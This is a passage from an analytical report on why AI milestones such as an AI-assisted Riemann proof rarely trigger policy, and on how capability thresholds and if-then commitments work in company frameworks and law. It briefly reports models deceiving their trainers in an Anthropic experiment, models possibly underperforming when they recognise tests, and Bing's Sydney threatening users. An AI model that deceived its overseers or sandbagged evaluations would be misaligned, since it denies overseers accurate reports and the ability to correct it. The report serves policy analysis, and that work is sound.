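Suppose a hundred people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 acts without waiting for anyone, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to act, then the person with threshold 2, and so on until all hundred have acted. If the person with threshold 1 had threshold 2 instead, only the first person would act, because everyone else would need at least two people to act before them. This change raises the average threshold only from 49.5 to 49.51.

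If an event made everyone slightly bolder and lowered every threshold above 0 by one, some people in the second group would again be willing to follow the first person, and all hundred would act. In a third group, one person has threshold 0 and the other 99 have threshold 10. On average these people are much readier to act than those in the first group, yet only one of them does. The same event would lower the 99 thresholds from 10 to 9, and still only one person would act.

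A weak public response to a milestone is therefore poor evidence of how worried people were in private. Who moves first also matters. A group that stalls after one person acts may need only one more volunteer, and action by a large jurisdiction such as the EU could meet several governments' thresholds for acting at once.

The model fits rival governments less well. In the model, people become more willing to act when others act. But a country that wants to lead in AI may become less willing to restrain its own developers when its competitors restrain theirs, because it then has more to gain by going ahead.

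### Getting used to progress

People can also miss the importance of a result because they compare it with the one before. Suppose an official would reconsider AI policy if a system's score on some test jumped by 20 points. If the score rises by five points every few months, it can go from 40 to 90 without the official ever reconsidering the policy.

In 2026, AI results in mathematics came in quick succession. Williams recounts that on 20 May OpenAI announced the first solution by a language model to a fairly famous problem, the Erdős unit distance conjecture. In September the company solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. In October it released more than 700 results at once. People who had followed these results were less likely to be shocked by what came next.

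Expectations can adjust within days. Mowshowitz quotes the writer Patrick McKenzie, who observed after the Riemann proof that prediction markets put the chance of someone resolving P versus NP before 2028 at more than 50%, up from 5% a week earlier. Mowshowitz thought the new odds for P versus NP, the central open question in computer science, were an overreaction. But traders who believed them would have little reason to be surprised by a solution, so one of the few remaining mathematical results that could have shocked people had become much less shocking.

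The same thing happens with more frightening technology. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, point out that police use of drones to drop tear gas caused regional outrage in 2018 and 2024 but no lasting response. In Ukraine, soldiers have surrendered to robots, and the press has covered it as defence industry news.

### Warning shots are conclusions

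The essayist Gwern argues in *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?* that a warning shot "is a conclusion, not a fact or observation". His example is Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing Chat that threatened users in 2023. Some people saw an early case of an AI system turning on its users, while others saw a minor bug that Microsoft could patch. Many found the threats funny because Sydney could not carry them out, and people set its messages to music. Hardly anyone was surprised when later models imitated Sydney.

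Gwern argues that a warning shot is by definition an event in which nothing terrible happened. People who already believe in the danger think the world had a narrow escape, while those who don't can take the lack of harm as proof of safety. Gwern points to the Cold War, whose near misses people have used to argue both that nuclear war was close and that it was never going to happen. Someone who promises to worry about AI after a warning shot is therefore committing only to worry once something convinces them.

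Naming the event in advance would avoid this circularity, but Holly Elmore, founder of the campaign group PauseAI US, doubts that this is enough. She argues that an event moves only people who have already worked out what it would mean. In her account, an effective warning shot gives people information that they already knew would confirm the danger, in a form they recognise quickly, and points to a next step.

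Elmore's main example is her own reaction to ChatGPT. She knew enough linguistics to have a view on how hard it would be for a machine to learn language, so when she saw ChatGPT hold a conversation, she immediately concluded that AI beyond human level could arrive in her lifetime. She left her job in another field and started PauseAI US within months, while millions of other people who had seen ChatGPT do the same thing carried on with their usual work.

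Elmore also gives examples of failures. AI safety researchers had long said that a model deceiving its trainers would be a reason to stop development. When an experiment at Anthropic found a model doing something like this, they argued about whether it was what they had meant. She says the same happened with the Turing test, when experts disputed whether each new version counted and the public lost interest.

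This is mostly the experience of one campaigner, Elmore, who has an interest in the conclusion because it makes her group's work of persuading people essential. ChatGPT also put AI on the agenda of legislators who had done no such preparation. But her account helps explain why those legislators agreed so little about what to do.

### The Riemann proof

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a test of all these explanations, because at least one prominent person had said in advance that this result would be a danger sign, and independent experts confirmed the proof within a day.

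The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that the points where the Riemann zeta function equals zero all lie on a single line, apart from some easily located exceptions. The position of these points determines how precisely mathematicians can estimate the number of primes below any given number.

In August 2026, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* reported that an unreleased version of Claude had tried and failed to prove the hypothesis, but had raised the proven minimum share of these points that lie on the line. Two days later, Howlett's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* explained the partial advance to readers of Scientific American.

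Fourteen weeks after Anthropic's post, the company had a full proof. Golden (2026) reports in *Man claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems with AI* that Levent Alpöge made the discovery late on Sunday 15 November. He asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether he could announce it, because the company was about to hold its initial public offering. He published on Friday, the day after the offering. So the public learned of the result five days after the discovery, and only because Alpöge and the company chose to release it.

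Alpöge set the direction by combining two ideas that worked in a simpler setting. Claude supplied much of what followed, and Alpöge wrote that it "far outpaced me near the finish line". He released the proof in Lean, a programming language whose kernel, a small program, checks that each step follows from earlier ones.

#### How mathematicians checked it

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, began posting results the same day. All 175,187 modules of the code compiled without errors, according to the log he kept up to date in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026). The proof relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, and two independently written kernels accepted all of it.

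On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that experts had carefully vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and that dozens of people had successfully compiled Alpöge's code. It also certified that two separate tools had confirmed that his theorem matched Mathlib's statement exactly, and that several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, had found the proof valid.

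The volunteers also guarded against faulty checkers and malicious code. Two of the checkers have formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof if standard set theory is sound. They ran the checks on an exported copy of the proof, where any malicious code hidden in the original files could not interfere. The Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" in the result.

This speed removed one of the usual reasons to wait. A published reanalysis corrected the percentile for GPT-4's bar exam score about a year after OpenAI reported it. With the Riemann proof, people could start arguing about its significance the next day.

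But nobody could yet explain the proof. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge first said a written version would run to more than 250,000 pages, then admitted that he had been joking and that it would be about 60,000. The *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Association for Human Mathematics, 2026) objected that no human could claim to understand such a document or take responsibility for it, and that no mathematician could be fully certain the proof was correct. The machine checks answered the objection about correctness, but not the one about understanding. *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* (Forshaw, 2026) reports that the Clay Mathematics Institute was still undecided in early December about whether to pay the prize, because its rules were written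 before anyone expected an AI to help win it.

#### How surprising it was

Few people had expected a proof so soon. Williams reports that experienced forecasters had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of 2026. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050.

The expected date on Metaculus was in the 2040s as late as July, then moved to 2035. Mowshowitz cautions that many users don't update their forecasts often, so their real expectation was probably somewhat earlier than 2035, though nowhere near 2026. When someone asked Claude for the odds of a proof within a 40-day window, it gave 0.05%.

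Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, called the announcement a huge surprise even after the many results in October. It seems that people who were used to AI solving famous problems still did not expect it to solve this one.

#### What people took it to mean

Yudkowsky wrote that the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including making better AI. He compared the announcement to a private company revealing that it had a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%. Uranium at that level is not weapons-grade, but the same process might soon enrich it further.

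He also thought the result avoided the selection problem that had weakened earlier ones. When a company announces hundreds of solved problems, they may be the ones that happened to suit AI. The Riemann hypothesis was a single target that people had named beforehand. Snider (2026) disagrees with Yudkowsky's pessimism in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, but confirms that Yudkowsky had called solving the hypothesis a dangerous threshold in advance.

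It is less clear how many others had done so. Williams traces the problem's symbolic importance partly to Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in which an AI system told to prove the hypothesis converts the solar system into computing hardware. That scenario is about an AI pursuing a harmless goal by disastrous means. Bostrom did not propose that a proof serve as an alarm, and officials had never agreed to treat it as one.

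The opposing interpretation, which Williams suggests, is that the intelligence behind the proof might not extend far beyond abstract fields such as maths and coding. AI could then settle the hardest mathematical questions and still struggle to plan a wedding. But Williams acknowledges that the proof could also foreshadow faster progress in AI itself.

Snider accepts that AI may soon make similar leaps in AI research, but disputes that the proof makes a catastrophe more likely. AI became superhuman at research before it could act independently across the real world, and Snider considers this order lucky for safety. The companies had been training for both abilities, so the order was a coincidence. Snider's argument would be much weaker if AI became able to act independently soon after it became superhuman at research.

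Other people saw no reason to change their minds. In *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine* (2026), Häggström describes a fellow researcher who told him, less than a week after the announcement, that AI was incapable of genuine creativity because no AI had ever thought of a question as good as Riemann's. By contrast, the mathematician Kit Yates wrote in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) that people would remember the proof as the moment they realised AI had overtaken them in perhaps the hardest kind of thinking.

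Yudkowsky, Gwern and Elmore would each have predicted roughly this range of reactions. Everyone who accepted the computer checks agreed on what had happened but disagreed about what it implied, mostly according to their earlier beliefs.

#### What companies and governments did

Company leaders reacted within days. The Korea Daily's *Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published a post titled "Superintelligence is Arriving" on 22 November. He wrote that even building the atomic bomb was homework by comparison, and urged the industry to stop assuming that superintelligence was inevitable and to spend the next year strengthening human control. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies agree on a limit on how capable their models could become.

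These statements count against Yudkowsky's point about embarrassment. In 2017 he expected senior figures to keep mocking anyone who worried about AGI until very near the end. By late 2026, the head of AI at one of the world's largest companies could announce that superintelligence had arrived without seeming eccentric. Either embarrassment was never the main obstacle to action, or the end is closer than most governments assume.

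People can also discount a warning because of who gives it. Analysts told The Korea Daily that the companies made the statements to deflect criticism, get ahead of regulation and hold back Anthropic, which had just dominated the news with its share sale and the proof. Those motives may be real, but they have no bearing on whether the warnings are correct. An official who wants to wait could still cite the motives as a reason.

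Governments did little that anyone can trace to the proof. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, but incidents involving AI agents had been adding to pressure on governments for months. In Washington, Democrats were pushing for a Senate committee to oversee AI before the proof appeared. As of 4 December, no government appears to have announced a new duty or limit on developers because of the proof. The response so far rates at most 1 on the response scale.

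### Scoring two milestones

The MIRI researchers published a framework in 2026 with eight criteria for judging whether an event could work as a warning shot. The event has to be likely to happen, and timely enough to leave room for a response. It has to be visceral, meaning that it makes a strong impression, as well as sudden and unexpected. People have to attribute it to AI, and it has to produce a backlash against further AI development instead of enthusiasm for it. A well-formed policy response has to be available, with advocates in a position to promote it.

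The researchers used it to assess possible disasters, including pandemics, new weapons and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They concluded that there may never be a warning shot that leads to an adequate response. A pandemic caused with AI's help, for example, would be visceral and sudden, but investigators might never establish that AI was involved, and governments might respond by using more AI to develop vaccines. A military demonstration of AI would probably make other armed forces want the same technology.

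The table shows how GPT-4's bar exam pass and the Riemann proof score on each of the criteria. The scores are original to this report, and a reader could reasonably raise or lower several of them by one step.

| Criterion | Bar exam pass, March 2023 | Riemann proof, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | Pass: it happened | Pass: it happened |
| Timely | Pass: governments had years to respond | Uncertain: depends on how soon AI speeds up its own development |
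| Visceral | Fail: one score among many in a product launch | Uncertain: worldwide headlines, but few people felt affected |
| Sudden | Pass: a huge gain in one model generation | Pass: from a failed attempt to a full proof in fourteen weeks |
| Unexpected | Uncertain: the public had already seen ChatGPT | Pass: forecasters expected it about a decade later |
| Attributed to AI | Pass | Pass: Alpöge credited Claude with much of the work |
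| Backlash | Fail: it helped to sell legal software | Uncertain: calls for limits alongside celebration |
| Response available | Uncertain: the EU had a draft law, but not one tied to exam scores | Uncertain: several proposals, none with broad agreement |

The Riemann proof does better on the criteria than the bar exam pass, mainly because it was more surprising and worried more people. But the researchers treat the criteria as requirements for a successful warning shot, so one clear failure can be enough to prevent success, however many other criteria an event meets. If an event had an independent 80% chance of meeting each of the eight criteria, it would meet all of them only about 17% of the time. But the criteria are not independent, since an event that frightens people is also more likely to cause a backlash.

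MIRI wants an immediate halt to advances in general AI, and its researchers chose criteria for an event that could bring about strict limits. Governments can make large policy shifts in response to events that don't meet those criteria. South Korea pledged 1 trillion won after AlphaGo out of enthusiasm and some fear of falling behind, without any backlash against AI. The framework is therefore a better guide to whether a milestone will lead to a 3 or a 4 on the response scale than to whether it will lead to new spending.

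Response availability is also the criterion people can most influence before an event. A government could have decided years ago what it would do if an AI system proved the Riemann hypothesis, but nobody could have made the hypothesis more frightening to the general public. The MIRI researchers left this criterion out of their assessments because it depends little on the event itself, but they described it as an area where people working on AI governance could have a large effect.

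## The difficulty of writing capability thresholds in advance

In 2023, AI companies began naming abilities that no AI system yet had and promising what they would do if a model gained them. Their experience since then helps explain why governments have rarely tied laws to what a model can do.

### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment is a promise to take a stated measure if a model reaches a stated level of ability. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) works through one example in detail. Holden Karnofsky helped develop the idea and discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

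Karnofsky's example of a tripwire starts from a threat. Few people know how to make a chemical or biological weapon that could cause a catastrophe, and a capable enough model might give expert advice to anyone who asked. The tripwire is the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of success, perhaps more than 10%. He assumes this person has a college education and a moderate amount of time and money, but no relevant expertise.

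If a model has this ability, its developer may release it only in ways that reliably stop a determined user from getting the advice. The developer must also store the model's weights where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal them, because anyone who has the weights can remove the model's training to refuse. A developer that cannot do both must not release or even keep the model. In practice, the developer must pause development when tests suggest the model is close to the tripwire.

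People who disagree about the future of AI can accept the same promise to act if AI gains a certain ability. Those who expect the ability next year think the promise will soon force companies to act, while those who think the ability will never come expect the promise to require only some tests.

Capability thresholds are difficult to write in advance because the capabilities are difficult to test. Ideally, researchers would give one group of novices laboratory equipment and the model, give another group only the equipment, and count how many people in each group produced a weapon. Nobody can run that experiment safely, so testers use substitutes. They can set similarly difficult laboratory tasks that use a harmless organism. They can have a human expert play the part of a future model, then study which steps the novices needed help with. Most often, they ask the model questions about chemistry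 and biology.

A low score on these quick tests is reassuring, since a model that does badly on basic questions is unlikely to replace an expert adviser, but a high score settles little because the questions are much easier than the task that matters. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, expected models to outgrow the easy tests and proposed preparing "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone could run within about a year. One would test whether a model could guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making such a weapon. If a model passed, no practical test could show that it lacked the dangerous ability, so Karnofsky argues that the developer should act as though the model had it.

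### Why a bar exam pass makes a poor tripwire

If a government had announced in 2020 that it would act when an AI system passed the bar exam, it would still have had to decide what action to take. Passing the exam does not indicate a specific danger, so the result would not have helped the government choose a measure.

Karnofsky wants a tripwire to be linked to a plausible threat that would be expensive or slow to guard against. He looked for threats with a real chance of doing more than $100 billion of damage, or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion. He also wants the ability to be described precisely enough to guide the design of a limit eval, and to be one that might appear fairly soon. Passing the bar exam meets only the last of these conditions. A pass is also a test result rather than an ability, so a government that used it as a trigger would already have settled for the easy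 test.

A model that knows the law might cause harms such as bad advice or fewer jobs for junior lawyers, which would build up over many small cases. Karnofsky says that if-then commitments suit dangers that have to be prevented, and that it may be better to notice and correct gradual harms like these as they appear.

A government could still have written a tripwire for the legal system. It could have planned to test, in a mock court registry, whether a model can file thousands of plausible lawsuits a day without a lawyer. If a model passed, people who file claims would have to go through identity checks, to guard against someone flooding the courts. The damage from such a flood would fall far short of Karnofsky's $10 billion, but the courts would have a response ready.

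His own six candidates are all specific abilities, and none refers to an exam, a Turing test or AGI. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, with separate tripwires for helping a novice and for helping a state. Two concern cyberattacks. The others are making professional persuasion far more cost-effective and automating AI research.

### Compute, capability and risk

Legislators have mostly avoided using capabilities as regulatory triggers. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) explains this choice by comparing three things a threshold can measure.

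A compute threshold depends on the number of calculations used to train a model. Koessler and colleagues call this a very imperfect proxy for risk, but a developer can work it out before training begins. A common rule of thumb is six operations for each of the model's parameters (its weights) and each token (a word or part of a word) of training text. For a model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens, this gives

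6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25.

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, so a developer would know months ahead that the stricter duties applied. No one can know in the same way, before a model is trained, whether it will be able to find software flaws.

A capability threshold depends on what the model can do, which is a better guide to the danger but harder to measure. A risk threshold, a type used in other industries, directly specifies how much harm is acceptable. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that prevents a safe landing should not exceed one in a billion per hour of flight. British nuclear regulators do not accept a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per year of a plant's operation.

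Estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to be the main trigger for safety measures. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using capability as the main trigger, with compute as a first filter to decide which models deserve a closer look. Risk thresholds would help set the capability thresholds. They add that regulators have the most legitimacy to choose an acceptable level of risk, although companies have so far written most of the thresholds.

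The experts who advised Governor Newsom reached a similar view in their June 2025 report. They thought thresholds based only on general features of a developer, such as its size, were usually undesirable. Among measures of cost, they preferred training compute, but they advised combining it with other measures. They found triggers based on risk evaluations or observed effects promising but hard to put into practice. SB 53 then used the two simplest measures, compute and revenue. It defines frontier models as those trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

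Compute has since become a worse filter. If better methods allowed a rival to match the model in the example above with 100 billion parameters and 5 trillion tokens, its training would take 3 × 10^24 operations, less than a third of the European threshold. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said that most of the Claude models released that year, including those that advanced the frontier, had each taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and in many cases far fewer. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported his remark in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Some of the world's most capable models may therefore fall below California's threshold, depending on how the law counts later rounds of training. The European threshold is ten times lower, and the Commission can also designate a model that falls below it.

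The laws in California, New York and the EU address capability indirectly, by requiring developers to publish safety frameworks in which they set their own capability thresholds. California's SB 53 penalizes a company for failing to follow its own framework but sets no common minimum that the framework has to meet, so a company can choose vague thresholds.

### Expected harm

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, try to design such a common minimum. For the misuse of AI in cyberattacks, they start from a simple formula:

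expected harm = number of attempts × probability of success × harm per success.

One way to estimate the harm a model adds is to calculate the expected harm from each type of attack with and without AI, then add up the differences. If criminals attempt one type of attack 1,000 times a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs $5 million, the expected annual harm is 1,000 × 0.02 × $5 million, or $100 million. If a new model raises attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 4%, the expected harm becomes $300 million, so the model adds $200 million.

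The added harm also depends on how the company releases the model. Anterola and colleagues multiply the harm by an exposure factor, which is 1 if anyone can use the model through the company's servers. At that factor, the model in the example adds $200 million in harm a year. It adds $10 million if the company admits only vetted customers and the factor falls to 0.05, and $300 million if the company publishes the weights and the factor rises to 1.5. A limit of $50 million would allow only the restricted release, although the model's abilities are the same in all three cases.

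One estimate is that public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, would add about $68 billion of harm a year. The same analysis compares this with the $1 billion of property damage from a single incident that counts as catastrophic under SB 53. To keep the added annual harm below $1 billion, the company would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of what public access would bring.

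These numbers are less reliable than they look. The baseline of $500 billion in annual cybercrime losses could plausibly be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Anterola and colleagues chose the exposure factors and many of the other inputs themselves. They also did not count AI's benefits to defenders, although 73% of the total comes from common crimes such as phishing, where they think AI defences are strongest. Removing those crimes would leave about $18 billion, and also using the lowest baseline would leave about $3.7 billion, still above the limit. The case against unrestricted release therefore holds even if two of the inputs are badly wrong. It is much less certain that vetting customers would be enough, because that depends on how many criminals get past the checks, which few companies publish.

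The method fails for biological weapons. An attack needs several stages to succeed in turn, so its overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. Suppose four stages have a 50%, 10%, 10% and 20% chance of success. The overall chance is 0.1%. If a model made the first stage, planning, certain to succeed, the overall chance would only double to 0.2%. If it doubled the chance at every stage, the overall chance would rise sixteenfold to 1.6%.

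Quick tests mostly measure the planning stage, where models already score near the maximum. The practical stages are harder to test, and there are too few real attacks to show how often anyone succeeds at them. Some stages can be completed in more than one way, so blocking one route may not stop an attacker. Anterola and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet defend a specific numerical threshold for biological risk. They could describe only the evidence a threshold would need, mainly expert estimates of how much AI helps at the practical stages.

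### GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview

Anterola and colleagues compared the thresholds for cyberattacks that the three leading American companies had in force in early 2026.

| Company | What would trigger the threshold |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | The model helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| OpenAI, "High" | The model automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws |
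| OpenAI, "Critical" | Without human help, the model finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems, or invents and carries out new kinds of attack from a high-level goal |
| Anthropic | No threshold |

Google DeepMind defines its threshold by consequences and OpenAI defines its by abilities, so a model could meet OpenAI's "High" threshold without meeting Google DeepMind's. In an earlier version of its policy, Anthropic named cyberattacks as a possible serious risk but said the right threshold was not yet clear. It dropped the category in Version 3.0, in February 2026, but continued to test for it.

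Two months later, two models showed the difference a written threshold makes. Both attempted TLO, a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, averaged 16 steps and never finished. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April, completed the attack in two of ten runs, and Mythos Preview did so in six of ten in the more recent of two evaluations.

OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as "High", added safeguards, opened a special-access programme for trusted users and published the test results. Anterola and colleagues call this a functioning threshold commitment. Mythos Preview would also have met OpenAI's definition of "High", but Anthropic's policy did not require a response because it had no cyber threshold.

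Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview even though it had no threshold for cyberattacks. Instead of releasing the model to the public, it gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws in important software. In this case the company without a threshold imposed the tighter restriction. A written threshold does not guarantee more caution, but it lets outsiders check whether a company kept its promises. Anthropic could have released Mythos Preview to everyone without breaking any promise about cyberattacks.

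The results are less conclusive about which model was stronger. Two models that each succeeded 40% of the time would differ by at least four completions in ten runs each about one time in nine. In April the British AI Security Institute had reported only three completions out of ten for Mythos Preview. The institute also found that the model could discover and exploit real flaws by itself, which is better evidence of its strength than the gap on TLO.

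Anterola and colleagues propose that any model able to complete TLO should trigger stronger safeguards at every company. No model had done so before 2026, which makes the threshold easy to recognize. To avoid reacting to luck, they would require the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero. But with the method they chose, a single success always meets that requirement. A model that completes the attack 5% of the time would have a 40% chance of triggering the safeguards in ten runs and a 64% chance in twenty. If the lower end had to be above 1%, a single success in ten runs would not trigger them, but GPT-5.5's two successes still would.

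The threshold also has to specify how much computation the model may use during the test. Otherwise, a company could stay below the threshold by ending the test early, even though a patient attacker would let the model run longer. Models did up to 59% better when testers raised the token limit from 10 million to 100 million, and the improvement showed no sign of levelling off.

### Thresholds that worked

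GPT-5.5 is the clearest case of a threshold working as intended, and the other good example is Anthropic's threshold for chemical and biological weapons. In May 2025 the company could no longer rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic technical training to make such weapons. It activated the safeguards its policy attached to that level, known as ASL-3, including software that checks users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content. Later that year, OpenAI treated GPT-5 as "High" for biological risk, while saying it had no definitive evidence that the model met the definition.

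In both biological cases, the company acted because it could not show that the model was below the threshold. Karnofsky had recommended leaving this kind of margin, since tests are usually easier than the real task. The margin also means that an ambiguous result leads to more caution, whereas it would be a reason to carry on if the company had to prove that the danger was present before acting.

The successful thresholds also concerned abilities only a generation or two away. Anthropic (2026) explained when it announced its new policy that it had defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left the higher levels largely blank, because it could not specify safeguards for models several generations away. A single company could also implement the ASL-3 safeguards alone.

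OpenAI's biological threshold also captures gains that build up over several models, because it compares the help a novice gets from a model with the help available from 2021 tools. Suppose each new model makes a novice 1.3 times as likely to succeed as the previous one did, and the threshold is a doubling. The third model would reach the threshold when measured from a fixed starting point, since 1.3³ is about 2.2, but no model would ever reach it if each were compared only with its predecessor.

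### Thresholds that companies revised or dropped

Anthropic had also hoped that publishing evidence when a model crossed a threshold would convince governments and rival companies that the danger was real. In February 2026, it admitted that this had mostly not happened. Models had clearly come close to some thresholds, but the company often could not tell whether they had crossed them.

Anthropic's models came close to a warning level in its trials of biological help. According to Anterola and colleagues, the company had decided in advance to treat a doubling of participants' scores as a warning sign. Claude Opus 4 multiplied the scores by 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by 1.97. The next model, Opus 4.6, seemed slightly less helpful. The trials were small and reported no confidence intervals, so the shortfall of 0.03 and the later decline may both be due to chance. Models had also become better at recognising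 when they were being tested, so Opus 4.6 may have performed below its full ability. By the time larger laboratory studies finished, more powerful models were available.

The wording of thresholds also caused trouble. In April 2026 Anthropic said that, read literally, its higher biological threshold covered Opus 4.7 and "many models already", because they gave "significant help" to people working on new weapons. The company argued that this reading did not capture the risk the threshold was meant to describe, and said it would probably change the text. Its argument may well be right, since "significant help" could describe what a good search engine provides. But a government would not let a chemical plant settle a dispute about its own emissions limit, whereas Anthropic wrote the threshold, interpreted it, would probably rewrite it, and earned money from releasing the model.

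Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which contains these commitments, changed how they work. It separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and puts the most demanding measures in the second group. Anthropic also promised to publish a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls public targets rather than hard commitments, and a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Outside experts will review some of the reports.

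Anthropic gave three reasons. Test results were too ambiguous to make a strong public case, the political climate had turned against regulation, and no single company could implement some of the safeguards planned for higher levels. Protecting model weights from the most capable spy agencies, for example, would probably require government help. Anthropic said it could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have defeated their purpose.

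Anthropic wrote that government action on AI safety was "not something that is happening organically as AI becomes more capable". This directly supports the claim that milestones do not produce policy, and it comes from a company that had planned on them doing so. But the statement was also convenient for Anthropic, which was loosening its own promises. In the same post, Anthropic credited California, New York and the EU with new requirements, so its complaint was mainly about the United States federal government.

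GovAI, a British research centre, concludes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that it was better for Anthropic to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments it would not follow. GovAI welcomes the roadmap and the risk reports, but notes that they still rely largely on what the company says about itself. It also worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. Anterola and colleagues point to another loss, which is that later versions of the policy no longer name in advance the biological tests that would show that a model had crossed a threshold, so the company makes that judgement when it releases each model.

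Anthropic has kept revising its policy. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) took effect on 2 April, five days before the company announced Mythos Preview, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July. Frequent revision is reasonable when the science is this young, and Karnofsky had called the early commitments experiments and prototypes. But it makes the commitments weaker as promises, because a company can rewrite a threshold as its models approach it.

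OpenAI has also changed what it tracks. Its first framework, in 2023, included persuasion, which was also one of Karnofsky's candidate tripwires. The 2025 version removed persuasion and left it to other company policies.

#### The AGI clause

The best-known threshold in AI was in a commercial contract. Microsoft invested billions of dollars in OpenAI in return for rights to its technology, but those rights did not extend to AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached it. OpenAI could therefore have cut off its largest investor's access by declaring that it had reached AGI. The press reported in 2024 that the two companies had privately agreed on a financial test that defined AGI as a system able to generate about $100 billion in profit.

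Microsoft and OpenAI first replaced a judgement about intelligence in their agreement with a profit figure. In October 2025 they gave the decision on whether AGI had arrived to an independent panel, and extended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models until 2032 whatever the panel found. They reportedly removed the AGI condition altogether in April 2026. Both companies had good lawyers and a great deal of money at stake, yet they kept changing the test over several years. A legislature that wrote "AGI" into a statute would face the same problem, with many more parties who had reason to contest the definition.

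### Limiting perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist suggested a trigger that avoids these arguments over words. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict text, and that companies should compare models by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better.

To calculate it, testers show a model a text it has not seen and record the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. Log-perplexity, also called loss, is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities:

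L = −(1/n) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ).

Perplexity is e^L, where L is the average loss per token. If a model gives four successive tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, the loss is about 1.04 and the perplexity is about 2.8. On average, the model's uncertainty is equivalent to a choice among 2.8 equally likely options.

overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main figures. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce major results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70. If the logarithms are natural ones, as is usual, the typical probability given to the right token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the model that did the mathematics. Small changes in the number can evidently go with large changes in ability.

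Pretraining loss has also begun to fall faster. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, found that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would have taken almost three years at the old rate but would take less than five months at the new one, which leaves little time to negotiate a limit.

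This acceleration bears on the last threshold that Anterola and colleagues propose, which covers AI that automates AI research. They suggest a trigger of progress at least five times faster than the trend for at least three months, which they think is compatible with the wording all three companies already use. OpenAI's loss has been falling seven times faster for most of a year, which would meet the speed and duration conditions if loss were the measure. But Anterola and colleagues would use benchmark scores, and they also require that a model caused the acceleration, which nobody has shown.

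Pachocki suggests that each company promise not to go below an agreed loss until its ability to understand and monitor its models reaches some milestone. This is an if-then commitment that uses a number instead of a described ability. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, supported limits of this kind on 30 November. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that they want safeguards in place before each step up.

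#### Kaplan's reply

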